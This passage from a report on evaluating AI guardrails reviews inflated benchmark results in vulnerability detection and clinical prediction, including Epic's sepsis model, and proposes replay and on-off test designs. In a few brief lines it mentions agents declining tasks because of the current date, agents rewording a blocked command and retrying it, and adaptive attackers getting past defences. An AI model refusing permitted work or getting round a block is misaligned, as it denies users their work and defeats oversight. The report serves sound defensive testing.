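| DiverseVul | 60% | 3.3% |
| PrimeVul | 86–92% | 0% |

BigVul labelled every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable. Programmers often tidy up nearby code while fixing a flaw, so most of those functions were harmless. A detector that scores well on BigVul may therefore have learned to recognize functions that programmers edit during security fixes. CodeXGLUE had the same labelling problem, even though people had checked which changes were related to security.

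The label accuracy figures come from small samples checked by hand. Ding and colleagues checked 50 functions in each dataset they examined, including PrimeVul, which they built, so its high label accuracy is the builders' own result.

The models in that study are now more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. PrimeVul is still used, for example in *SecCodePRM* (2026), which presents a detector for unfinished code. *SecCodePRM* also tested general models on another dataset, where they had trouble recognizing flaws in partial programs and the new detector scored best. The builders again ran the test themselves, and no independent retest is on record yet.

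### How test information leaks into training

Copies of test functions in the training data are an example of data leakage, in which a model is trained on information that should be available only in the test. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, collects reviews that checked papers in many fields for leakage and similar errors. The reviewers found them in 11 of 58 papers in software engineering, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry, 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology and all 62 in radiology.

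Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish three main types of leakage. The simplest is a failure to keep training and test data apart, as with the copied functions. The effect of copies on a catch rate is easy to work out. If a share $d$ of the vulnerable test functions are copies, and the detector remembers all of them but catches only a share $c$ of new ones, its measured catch rate is

$$d + (1-d)\,c$$

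CVEFixes contains 18.9% copies, so a detector that catches every copy and half of new flaws would appear to catch 59%. Copies can therefore add several points to a score, but they can't by themselves explain a fall from 68% to 3%.

Test data can also leak into training when no prompt appears in both sets. Suppose a builder searches all the available prompts for the 50 words that best distinguish attacks from harmless requests, and only then sets some prompts aside for testing. The builder has already used the test prompts to choose the words, so the test score will be too high.

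Another type of leakage occurs when a model uses information it shouldn't have. A model that predicts infections from antibiotic orders will look accurate because doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, but it can't warn them of infections they don't yet suspect.

In the remaining type, the test cases don't represent the cases that the claim is about. Ding and colleagues describe a version they call time travel. If a researcher splits code into training and test sets at random, a detector may be trained on functions written in 2022 and tested on functions from 2018. In use, it would have to check code written after its training. They avoided this by training on older code and testing on newer code. A random split also inflated the score of Akhi's prompt-injection classifier.

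### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, whose medical records software many US hospitals use, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported that the original version had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in tests at three sites.

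In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which retested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 67% of those cases at the alert threshold the researchers used. It still raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis.

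Much of the gap came from how Epic labeled sepsis cases. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor acted. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could be counted as detecting sepsis that a doctor was already treating. Michigan used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and did not count alerts that came after a doctor had intervened.

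Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical value. Epic's result already had a construct validity problem, and moving the model to another hospital exposed it.

Other hospitals confirmed that the model was weak. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the original model and got an AUC of 0.65. Results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. Yet in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organizations were still using the model.

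### Retests of the revised sepsis model

Epic released a revised model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. Some of the Michigan critics took part in its largest retest, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The revised model's AUC was 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. This time the retest supported Epic's figures, and at two of the four health systems the model did better than Epic had reported.

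The alert threshold did not transfer nearly as well. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed to alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold, it would miss many more cases. The share of alerted patients who had sepsis also varied, from 13% to 26%.

The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis before they had a usable score. Wong and colleagues excluded them because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as misses, the catch rate there falls from 60% to 42%.

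All four health systems had tuned the model, so the study didn't measure how well it works as supplied. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Its AUC was 0.86 when calculated per patient, at the top of Epic's range, but only 0.62 when calculated per prediction.

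The two figures differ because the methods use different scores. For a patient with sepsis, the per-patient method uses the highest score in the eight hours before it began and ignores false alarms from earlier in the stay. For any other patient, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, which usually lasted only a few hours and so left little time for a false alarm. The per-prediction method checks, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. This is closer to the experience of a nurse receiving the alerts, and by this count only 4% of alerts were correct, compared with 14.5% per patient. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC dropped to 0.53 because early false alarms muted later warnings.

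Changing the definition of sepsis can shift the model's AUC about as much as changing hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) scored a locally trained version of the model on 198,494 visits using three official definitions. The patients and the model's scores were the same each time, but the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition. That 9-point range is almost as wide as the 10-point range across the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues.

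### Epic's other tools and Sepsis Watch

Patel and colleagues also collected outside tests of Epic's other prediction tools, 22 studies in all:

| What the tool predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening condition | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Death in the longer term | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
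| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Sepsis (original model) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |

Two of the six tools matched Epic's figures almost exactly, one fell slightly short and three did much worse.

Some of the larger gaps partly reflect which patients the outsiders chose. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life tool covered only cancer patients, and their AUCs were 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over, and its AUC was 0.82. Ranking patients by their risk of death is harder when all of them are seriously ill than when some are healthy. Epic's AUC of 0.89 may therefore have been accurate for a general population but a poor guide to the tool's performance on a cancer ward.

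Duke Health's sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, also performed well outside Duke. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites, and they reported little variation between sites. Some of the model's builders co-wrote the paper, so the test used new data but was not fully independent.

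### Which tools get retested

These tools are not a random sample. Outsiders are more likely to retest a tool they already doubt, and journal editors may find a popular tool's failure more interesting than its success. This could greatly inflate the apparent failure rate. Suppose 30 of 100 tools fail in new settings. Outsiders retest 12 of those 30 because the reported results look suspicious, but only 7 of the 70 tools that work. If all 12 failures and 4 of the 7 successes are published, 75% of the published retests will report a failure, although only 30% of the tools fail.

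The reviews that Kapoor and Narayanan gathered have the same weakness, because researchers tend to search a field for errors when they suspect it has them. The 62 flawed papers in radiology don't show that nearly all medical machine learning is flawed.

Some studies test a whole group of tools, which reduces the risk of picking only those that look weak. Durieux and colleagues ran 11 repair tools, Herbold and colleagues reran 24 methods, and Zimmermann and colleagues tried every valid pairing of their datasets. Their results were still mostly disappointing, so selective retesting can't fully explain why tools do worse in retests.

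The sepsis studies also suggest that critics don't only look for failures. Wong and Singh helped expose problems with the original model, and both co-wrote the study that reported that the revised model matched its developer's figures.

Selection can also favour builders. A team whose tool does badly at a partner hospital may decide not to publish, while a success like that of Sepsis Watch makes a good paper. Many tools are never tested independently because their owners don't give outsiders access.

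The hospitals that run retests are unusual too. University hospitals have the staff for these studies, but they also treat the most complicated patients. Wong and colleagues found that the revised sepsis model performed worse at the two health systems whose data came only from university hospitals. Retests at university hospitals may therefore make a tool look worse than it would in an ordinary hospital.

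### How far the comparison with guardrails goes

The gap between the builder's figure and the outside one varied too much across these fields to suggest a standard correction for a guardrail's reported catch rate. It was one point of AUC for one Epic tool and 65 points of F1 for a vulnerability detector. Even for a single sepsis model, the result depended on the hospital, the definition and the method of counting.

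The causes of these gaps are more likely than their sizes to apply to guardrails. Wrong labels, copied test cases and a change in the people or projects under test can inflate any classifier's score, and all three have already appeared in tests of guardrails. The sepsis thresholds are also relevant to companies that buy a guardrail with a preset blocking threshold. The guardrail may miss far more dangerous requests or block far more legitimate work than it did for its builder, even if it still ranks dangerous requests above harmless ones.

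The comparison is weaker for coded checks, because nearly all the retested tools learned patterns from past data instead of following fixed rules.

These fields also lack an opponent who adapts to the tool. Patients don't alter their symptoms to avoid a sepsis alert, and programmers rarely disguise their bugs, so these retests provide little evidence of how well guardrails withstand determined attackers.

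## Minimum evaluation designs

Most of the retests in medicine and software engineering came years after people had begun to rely on the tools. Builders of guardrails can do much of the same checking before they publish a claim, and broader claims need more of it. Design A is for a developer who claims that a guardrail works in one project, and Design B is for a builder who offers a guardrail to other people.

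### What published standards cover

Several published standards for other kinds of study overlap with these designs. Ralph and colleagues' *Empirical Standards for Software Engineering Research* (2020) came out of an initiative by ACM SIGSOFT, an association of software engineers, to spell out what the field expects of each type of study. ACM SIGSOFT's *The General Standard* requires a paper to disclose all major limitations and support its conclusions with explicit evidence. ACM SIGSOFT's *Empirical Standards* covers case studies, benchmarking and experiments with human participants, among other methods. It doesn't cover single-case experiments, in which a researcher repeatedly gives and withdraws a treatment in one case, although this is often the only kind of experiment a lone developer can run in daily work.

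The closest international guidance on AI testing is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, check that they have enough test items, and compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. But it leaves out tests of safeguards and most of the problems specific to testing agents.

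In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduced a draft on benchmark tests of language models and agents. A NIST draft from August offers a four-stage method for organizations that want to build their own assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The 2026 NIST document most relevant to guardrails is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published with NSA and CISA, where "super intelligence" is the US government's term for AI. It advises companies to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before deployment, and to work with independent evaluators. These practices are voluntary, and the document doesn't include an experimental design.

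Three other guidelines deal mainly with what researchers should report. Baltes and colleagues' 2025 guidelines for software engineering studies that use language models cover exact model versions, prompts and human checks of their output. The REFORMS checklist (2024), for research that uses machine learning, includes questions about leakage and how far the results generalize. TRIPOD+AI (2024), for medical prediction models, covers sample size and performance in different patient groups. All three make a weak test easier to recognize. But a developer could report fully and honestly on a guardrail that was never compared with anything, so Designs A and B also specify which comparisons to make.

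Following a standard doesn't guarantee a sound study. A session description from ESEIW (2022), a gathering of software engineering researchers, acknowledged that nobody had empirically validated the SIGSOFT standards, and nobody has validated Designs A and B either.

### Design A: a guardrail in one project

In the table, "synthesis" marks a step that applies general experimental practice to guardrails without following a particular published standard.

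| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the guardrail and record its version | Synthesis |
| 2. Write down the claim, the measure and the result that would refute the claim | International Network for the claim and measure, synthesis for the refuting result |
| 3. Collect incidents and near-misses that happen afterwards | NIST, NSA and CISA for near-misses, synthesis for the timing |
| 4. Replay each one with and without the guardrail, in isolated copies and in random order | Synthesis, modelled partly on Hassanzadeh Aliabadi |
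| 5. Score the runs without knowing which had the guardrail | Synthesis; International Network for checking automatic scores |
| 6. Measure false blocks on ordinary work | Synthesis |
| 7. If the failure is common, switch the guardrail on and off at random | What Works Clearinghouse for repeated switching, synthesis for the random schedule |
| 8. Report every run and all major limitations | ACM SIGSOFT |
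| 9. Repeat the replays after a model upgrade | Synthesis, after a proposal by Hassanzadeh Aliabadi |

Freezing the guardrail prevents the test cases from influencing its design. A developer who finds a bug in week three can fix it in a second copy, but the frozen copy must stay unchanged until the test ends.

The written claim should be specific enough for the test to prove it wrong. "The check protects my files" is too vague. A better claim is "Fewer runs lose unsaved work with the check than without it, and the check blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate commands," because the test could disprove either part.

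Serious accidents may be too few to test on, so near-misses are useful too. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The developer must find accidents and near-misses without using the guardrail's own log, because a sample selected by the guardrail will contain only cases it detects. For example, a script that compares the project with its last backup will find lost files whether or not the guardrail flagged anything.

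Each copy used for the replay should contain nothing from after the moment of the incident, because agents in the coding benchmark SWE-bench could find the answers to some tasks in the project's later history. It should also have no link to the real project. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends setting a false clock, because the current date led agents in his own replay to decline tasks. Simulated services can also hide failures. In the exam-grading project that Weber and colleagues describe, four features passed every automated test and then failed in use. One produced empty output because the real language model had cut its answer short, which the simulated model in the tests never did.

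Random order matters because conditions can change during the test. If a developer does all the runs without the guardrail on Monday and all the runs with it on Tuesday, an overnight change to the model would look like an effect of the guardrail.

Whoever scores the runs should receive records with the guardrail's messages removed. A program can check simple outcomes, such as whether a file still exists, and a person only needs to check a sample. The scorer should also note unfinished work and new problems, because a fix can cause failures of its own. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a background program to stop agents from editing outdated files, but it then caused file conflicts during the agents' sessions.

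### Log-only running and on-off periods

Running a guardrail in log-only mode can measure false blocks on ordinary work, which replays can't do because every replay starts from a failure. The guardrail checks each action and records what it would have blocked, but lets everything through. This supplies the denominators that an incident log lacks. It also shows what happened after each action the guardrail would have stopped, so the developer can tell whether blocking it would have prevented a disaster or only a harmless deletion of temporary files.

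Real accidents can happen during log-only running. That is reasonable where a backup can undo the damage, but not for an agent that can send payments or erase a customer's database. Log-only running also can't show how the agent would react to a block. The agent may give up, ask the user, or reach the same result another way. It may also reword the command and retry it, so one false alarm in the log could mean several interruptions in practice.

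The developer can measure the effect of real blocks in daily work by alternating between periods with the guardrail on and periods in log-only mode. This is a single-case experiment, a method that psychologists and teachers use when they have only one patient or pupil. A single switch proves little, because something else may have changed in the same week. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government programme that reviews education research, therefore requires at least three opportunities to see the effect at different times, which an off-on-off-on sequence provides.

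A random schedule also stops the developer from switching the guardrail on whenever the work looks risky. Suppose the guardrail is randomly assigned to four of eight weeks, which can be done in 70 ways. If the guardrail has no effect, the chance that the four weeks without it are the four worst is 1 in 70, or 0.014. Because projects also drift as work moves from one stage to the next, a fairer schedule randomizes within pairs of neighbouring weeks. Four pairs allow only 16 schedules, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.06. Five pairs lower it to 0.03.

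On-off periods suit failures that happen nearly every week, such as outdated numbers in the documentation, but are useless for accidents that happen twice a year. They also work better for coded checks than for rule files, because an agent following a rule may write notes that keep influencing it after the developer removes the rule.

### How many runs a replay needs

If a failure happens every time without the guardrail and never with it, a few runs in each condition are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. By the method used for the October replays, three runs in each condition give a one-sided p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, and four give 1/70, or 0.014.

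Most failures are less regular. If the agent makes the mistake in 30% of runs, the chance of seeing it three times in a row is under 3%, so a test with three runs per condition will nearly always be inconclusive even if the guardrail works perfectly. For a fall in the failure rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

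The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size.

| Failure rate without the guardrail | With the guardrail | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 17 |
| 30% | 10% | 60 |
| 30% | 20% | 290 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |

These are approximate minimums. The stricter exact test used for the three-run example would need about 70 runs per condition, not 60, to detect the fall from 30% to 10%.

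The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but repeats of one scenario form a cluster, like sessions in one project. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

How much an evaluator learns from repeating a question depends on how much results vary between attempts at the same question, compared with how much they vary between questions. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models' results were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical validity, results varied more between attempts and less between questions, so repeating a question is more informative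 there than in the table set.

Replaying the same scenarios in both conditions helps because a scenario's general difficulty then affects both equally. The guardrail may still work in one scenario and not in another, so the safest analysis calculates one difference per scenario and treats the scenario as the unit of analysis. For the same number of runs, 30 scenarios with two runs each are usually better than 12 with five, though a developer may not have 30 incidents to replay.

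### A worked example of Design A

Suppose a developer writes a check that stops a coding agent from running commands that would destroy unsaved work. On 1 June, the developer freezes the check and records the claim that fewer runs lose work with it than without it, and that it blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate commands. The claim fails if the 95% interval for the reduction in runs that lose work includes zero, or if the interval for the share of legitimate commands blocked reaches 1%.

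For ten weeks, the check runs in log-only mode while a separate program backs up the project every few minutes. The developer compares the backups, reads the session records, and finds 12 incidents and near-misses. The developer rebuilds each one in an isolated copy and runs it five times with the check and five times without, for a total of 120 runs in random order. A program looks for the unsaved files, and a colleague who doesn't know which runs had the check verifies a sample of the results.

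| Scenario | Runs that lost work, no check | Runs that lost work, with check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 3 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 6 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 7 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 8 to 12 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| All | 24 of 60 (40%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |

The loss rate fell by 30 percentage points. If all 120 runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 15 to 45 points. Treating the 12 scenarios as the units widens it to about 5 to 55. Even this wider interval excludes zero, so the results still support the first half of the claim. The check made a difference in six scenarios and helped in all six. If it were useless, the probability of that would be 1 in 64 (0.016).

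The data don't support a claim that the check prevents 75% of data loss, because a reduction of 5 points would mean a fall only from 40% to 35%. In scenario 7, the agent lost the work through the project's own clean-up script, which the check didn't recognize. The developer can now fix this, but these 12 scenarios can't fairly test the new version.

To test the second half of the claim, the developer uses the log, which shows that the check would have blocked 48 of 6,000 commands. The colleague reviews those 48, mixed with 600 randomly chosen commands that the check would have allowed, without seeing the check's results. Of the 48, 18 were dangerous and 30 were harmless. All 600 others were harmless. The false-block rate is therefore about 30 in 6,000, or 0.5%, with an interval from 0.3% to 0.7%, which is consistent with this half of the claim too. The interval would be somewhat wider if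 many of the false blocks came from the same few sessions.

The miss rate in daily work is still unclear. The colleague found no dangerous commands in a sample of 600 that the check had allowed, but by the rule of three, up to 0.5% of all allowed commands may have been dangerous. That would be about 30 commands, compared with the 18 that the check caught. Since the clean-up script had already caused one known miss, the miss rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 62%. A larger sample would narrow the range, but reviewing extra commands of the riskiest kinds, such as those that run the project's own scripts, would be more efficient.

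In October the developer switches to a new model and repeats the 120 runs. Without the check, the agent now loses work in only three runs, all in scenario 7, where the check doesn't help. The earlier result no longer applies to the developer's setup. The developer could reasonably keep the check anyway, because 55 clean runs in the other 11 scenarios can't rule out a rare accident and the check causes only about three false alarms a week.

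### Design B: a guardrail for other people

Someone who installs a guardrail from elsewhere needs to know how it performs in projects that its builder has never seen. Design B keeps the frozen tool, the written claim and the measurement of false blocks, and adds the following steps:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Test in several projects and with several models, using every model in every project | Synthesis |
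| 2. Include data from sources that played no part in building the tool | International Network for avoiding contaminated items, synthesis for whole sources |
| 3. Compare the tool with each step of the baseline ladder | International Network for using baselines, synthesis for the ladder |
| 4. Have people outside the team label the cases | Synthesis |
| 5. Report results for each project, model and source | TRIPOD+AI for results by group, synthesis for guardrails |
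| 6. Commission one test in which another party controls the cases | NIST, NSA and CISA for outside evaluators, synthesis for control of the cases |

Ten projects are a sensible minimum, but they provide only limited evidence that a guardrail generalizes. If the guardrail works in all ten, the exact calculation for zero failures still allows it to fail in up to 26% of similar projects. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 29 projects with no failures. These figures assume the builder picked the projects at random from those of likely users, but most builders pick whatever projects they can get.

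No practical number of models will support a claim about models in general, so the builder can limit the claim to named models, including at least two from different companies. Testing each model in each project lets the builder tell whether a poor result comes from the model, the project or the combination. The leave-one-dataset-out test is an easy way to measure how much a classifier depends on familiar sources, but the builder still needs some data from outside the whole collection.

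A builder comparing its tool with others must score them all the same way, but may use different prompts. The International Network explains that a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about what the model can do. The builder should therefore put as much effort into the short prompt for the general model as into the guardrail's settings, and record each revision of both.

Labelers should write down the rule behind each label and where the guardrail could have learned it. This would have exposed the main problem with the outside tests of auto mode, where the answer key depended on rules that neither the user nor the project had stated. At least two people should label each case independently. Where they disagree, the builder can report results with and without the disputed cases.

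In the last step, the outside party keeps the cases secret until the test is over, as happened with the withheld attacks on auto mode. Both sides should agree beforehand to publish the result whatever it is. In 2026, NIST began a programme in which developers can't see the test data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will initially focus on models that process both images and text, so makers of guardrails will have to find other testers for now. Outsiders can still check the scoring when the cases are secret. NIST guidance suggests releasing records for a representative part of the tasks and keeping the rest for later tests.

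A claim that a guardrail resists attackers also requires testers who adapt their attacks to it. *When Benchmarks Lie* cites work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), who got past twelve recent defences this way. The testers should know how the guardrail works, see its verdicts and have time to change their approach. The report should state how many people tried, for how long and with how many attempts. The number of attempts matters because attackers need to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through.

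### Cost, rare failures and fast-changing tools

Many developers will object to the cost of these evaluations, which is mostly for people's time, as it was in the exam-grading project. Rebuilding 12 incidents and reviewing 648 commands could easily take a week. Computing is cheap for small tasks. At the price of the October 2026 replays, about 12 cents a run, the 120 runs in the worked example would cost around $14.

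A developer can reduce the work by first running the task a few times without the guardrail. If the failure never appears, there is no point in running a large comparison on that task. A developer can also make a smaller claim, such as "this check stopped a bad deletion in my project," which needs only a record of the event. Only builders who want strangers to rely on their tools need to run all of Design B, and many of those are companies that can afford it.

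Rare failures are harder to test for. If an accident happens in one session out of 1,000, showing that a guardrail halves the rate would take about 47,000 sessions with the guardrail and as many without it. Replaying sessions from just before the dangerous moment reduces the number needed. But replays don't measure how often such moments occur, and a guardrail that does well in them may not prevent a kind of accident that nobody has thought of.

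For the worst failures, a developer may have to rely on knowing how the guardrail works. If a backup program is meant to keep copies out of the agent's reach, testing whether the agent can reach them is more useful than waiting for a disaster. Reporting severe failures separately also helps. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that accuracy scores treat all failures alike and can hide rare, irreversible ones. A developer can sensibly use a cheap, unproven guardrail against a catastrophe, provided that nobody advertises it as proven.

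Tests should be easy to repeat, which also answers the last objection, that models and tools change so quickly that any result will soon be out of date. Once a developer has built the copies and the scoring program, running the same scenarios on a new model takes little extra work. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests recording which model each rule was written for and setting a date to retest the rule. Without such a habit, rules accumulate. The rule text in his repository grew from 4,921 to 15,122 words in six weeks, even though he cut it by about a third during that time.

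Old scenarios become less useful as the developer improves the guardrail with them in mind, so each round of testing should include some recent incidents. If a company replaces a model every two months, a test that takes three months is too slow. A smaller test that finishes in a week, with the model version and date stated in the claim, will be more useful to people deciding whether to install the tool.

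### The least evidence for each claim

The figures below assume independent cases, so a test with many similar cases needs more of them.

| Claim | Least evidence | Approximate numbers |
|---|---|---|
| "It happened here" | A dated record of what the agent did, what the guardrail did and what damage followed or was likely | One event |
| "It works here" | Design A: later incidents replayed with and without the frozen guardrail, blind scoring, and false blocks measured on ordinary work | 60 runs per condition to detect a fall from 30% to 10%, spread over a dozen or more scenarios; 300 legitimate actions without a false block to show a rate below 1% |
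| "It works elsewhere" | Design B: unfamiliar projects and data, several named models, strong baselines, outside labels, separate results for each setting, and one test whose cases the builder doesn't control | Ten projects, which still allow failure in up to 26% of similar ones |
| "It resists attackers" | Design B, plus outside attackers who know how the guardrail works and can adapt to it | 300 different attacks without a success to put the success rate of such attacks below 1% |
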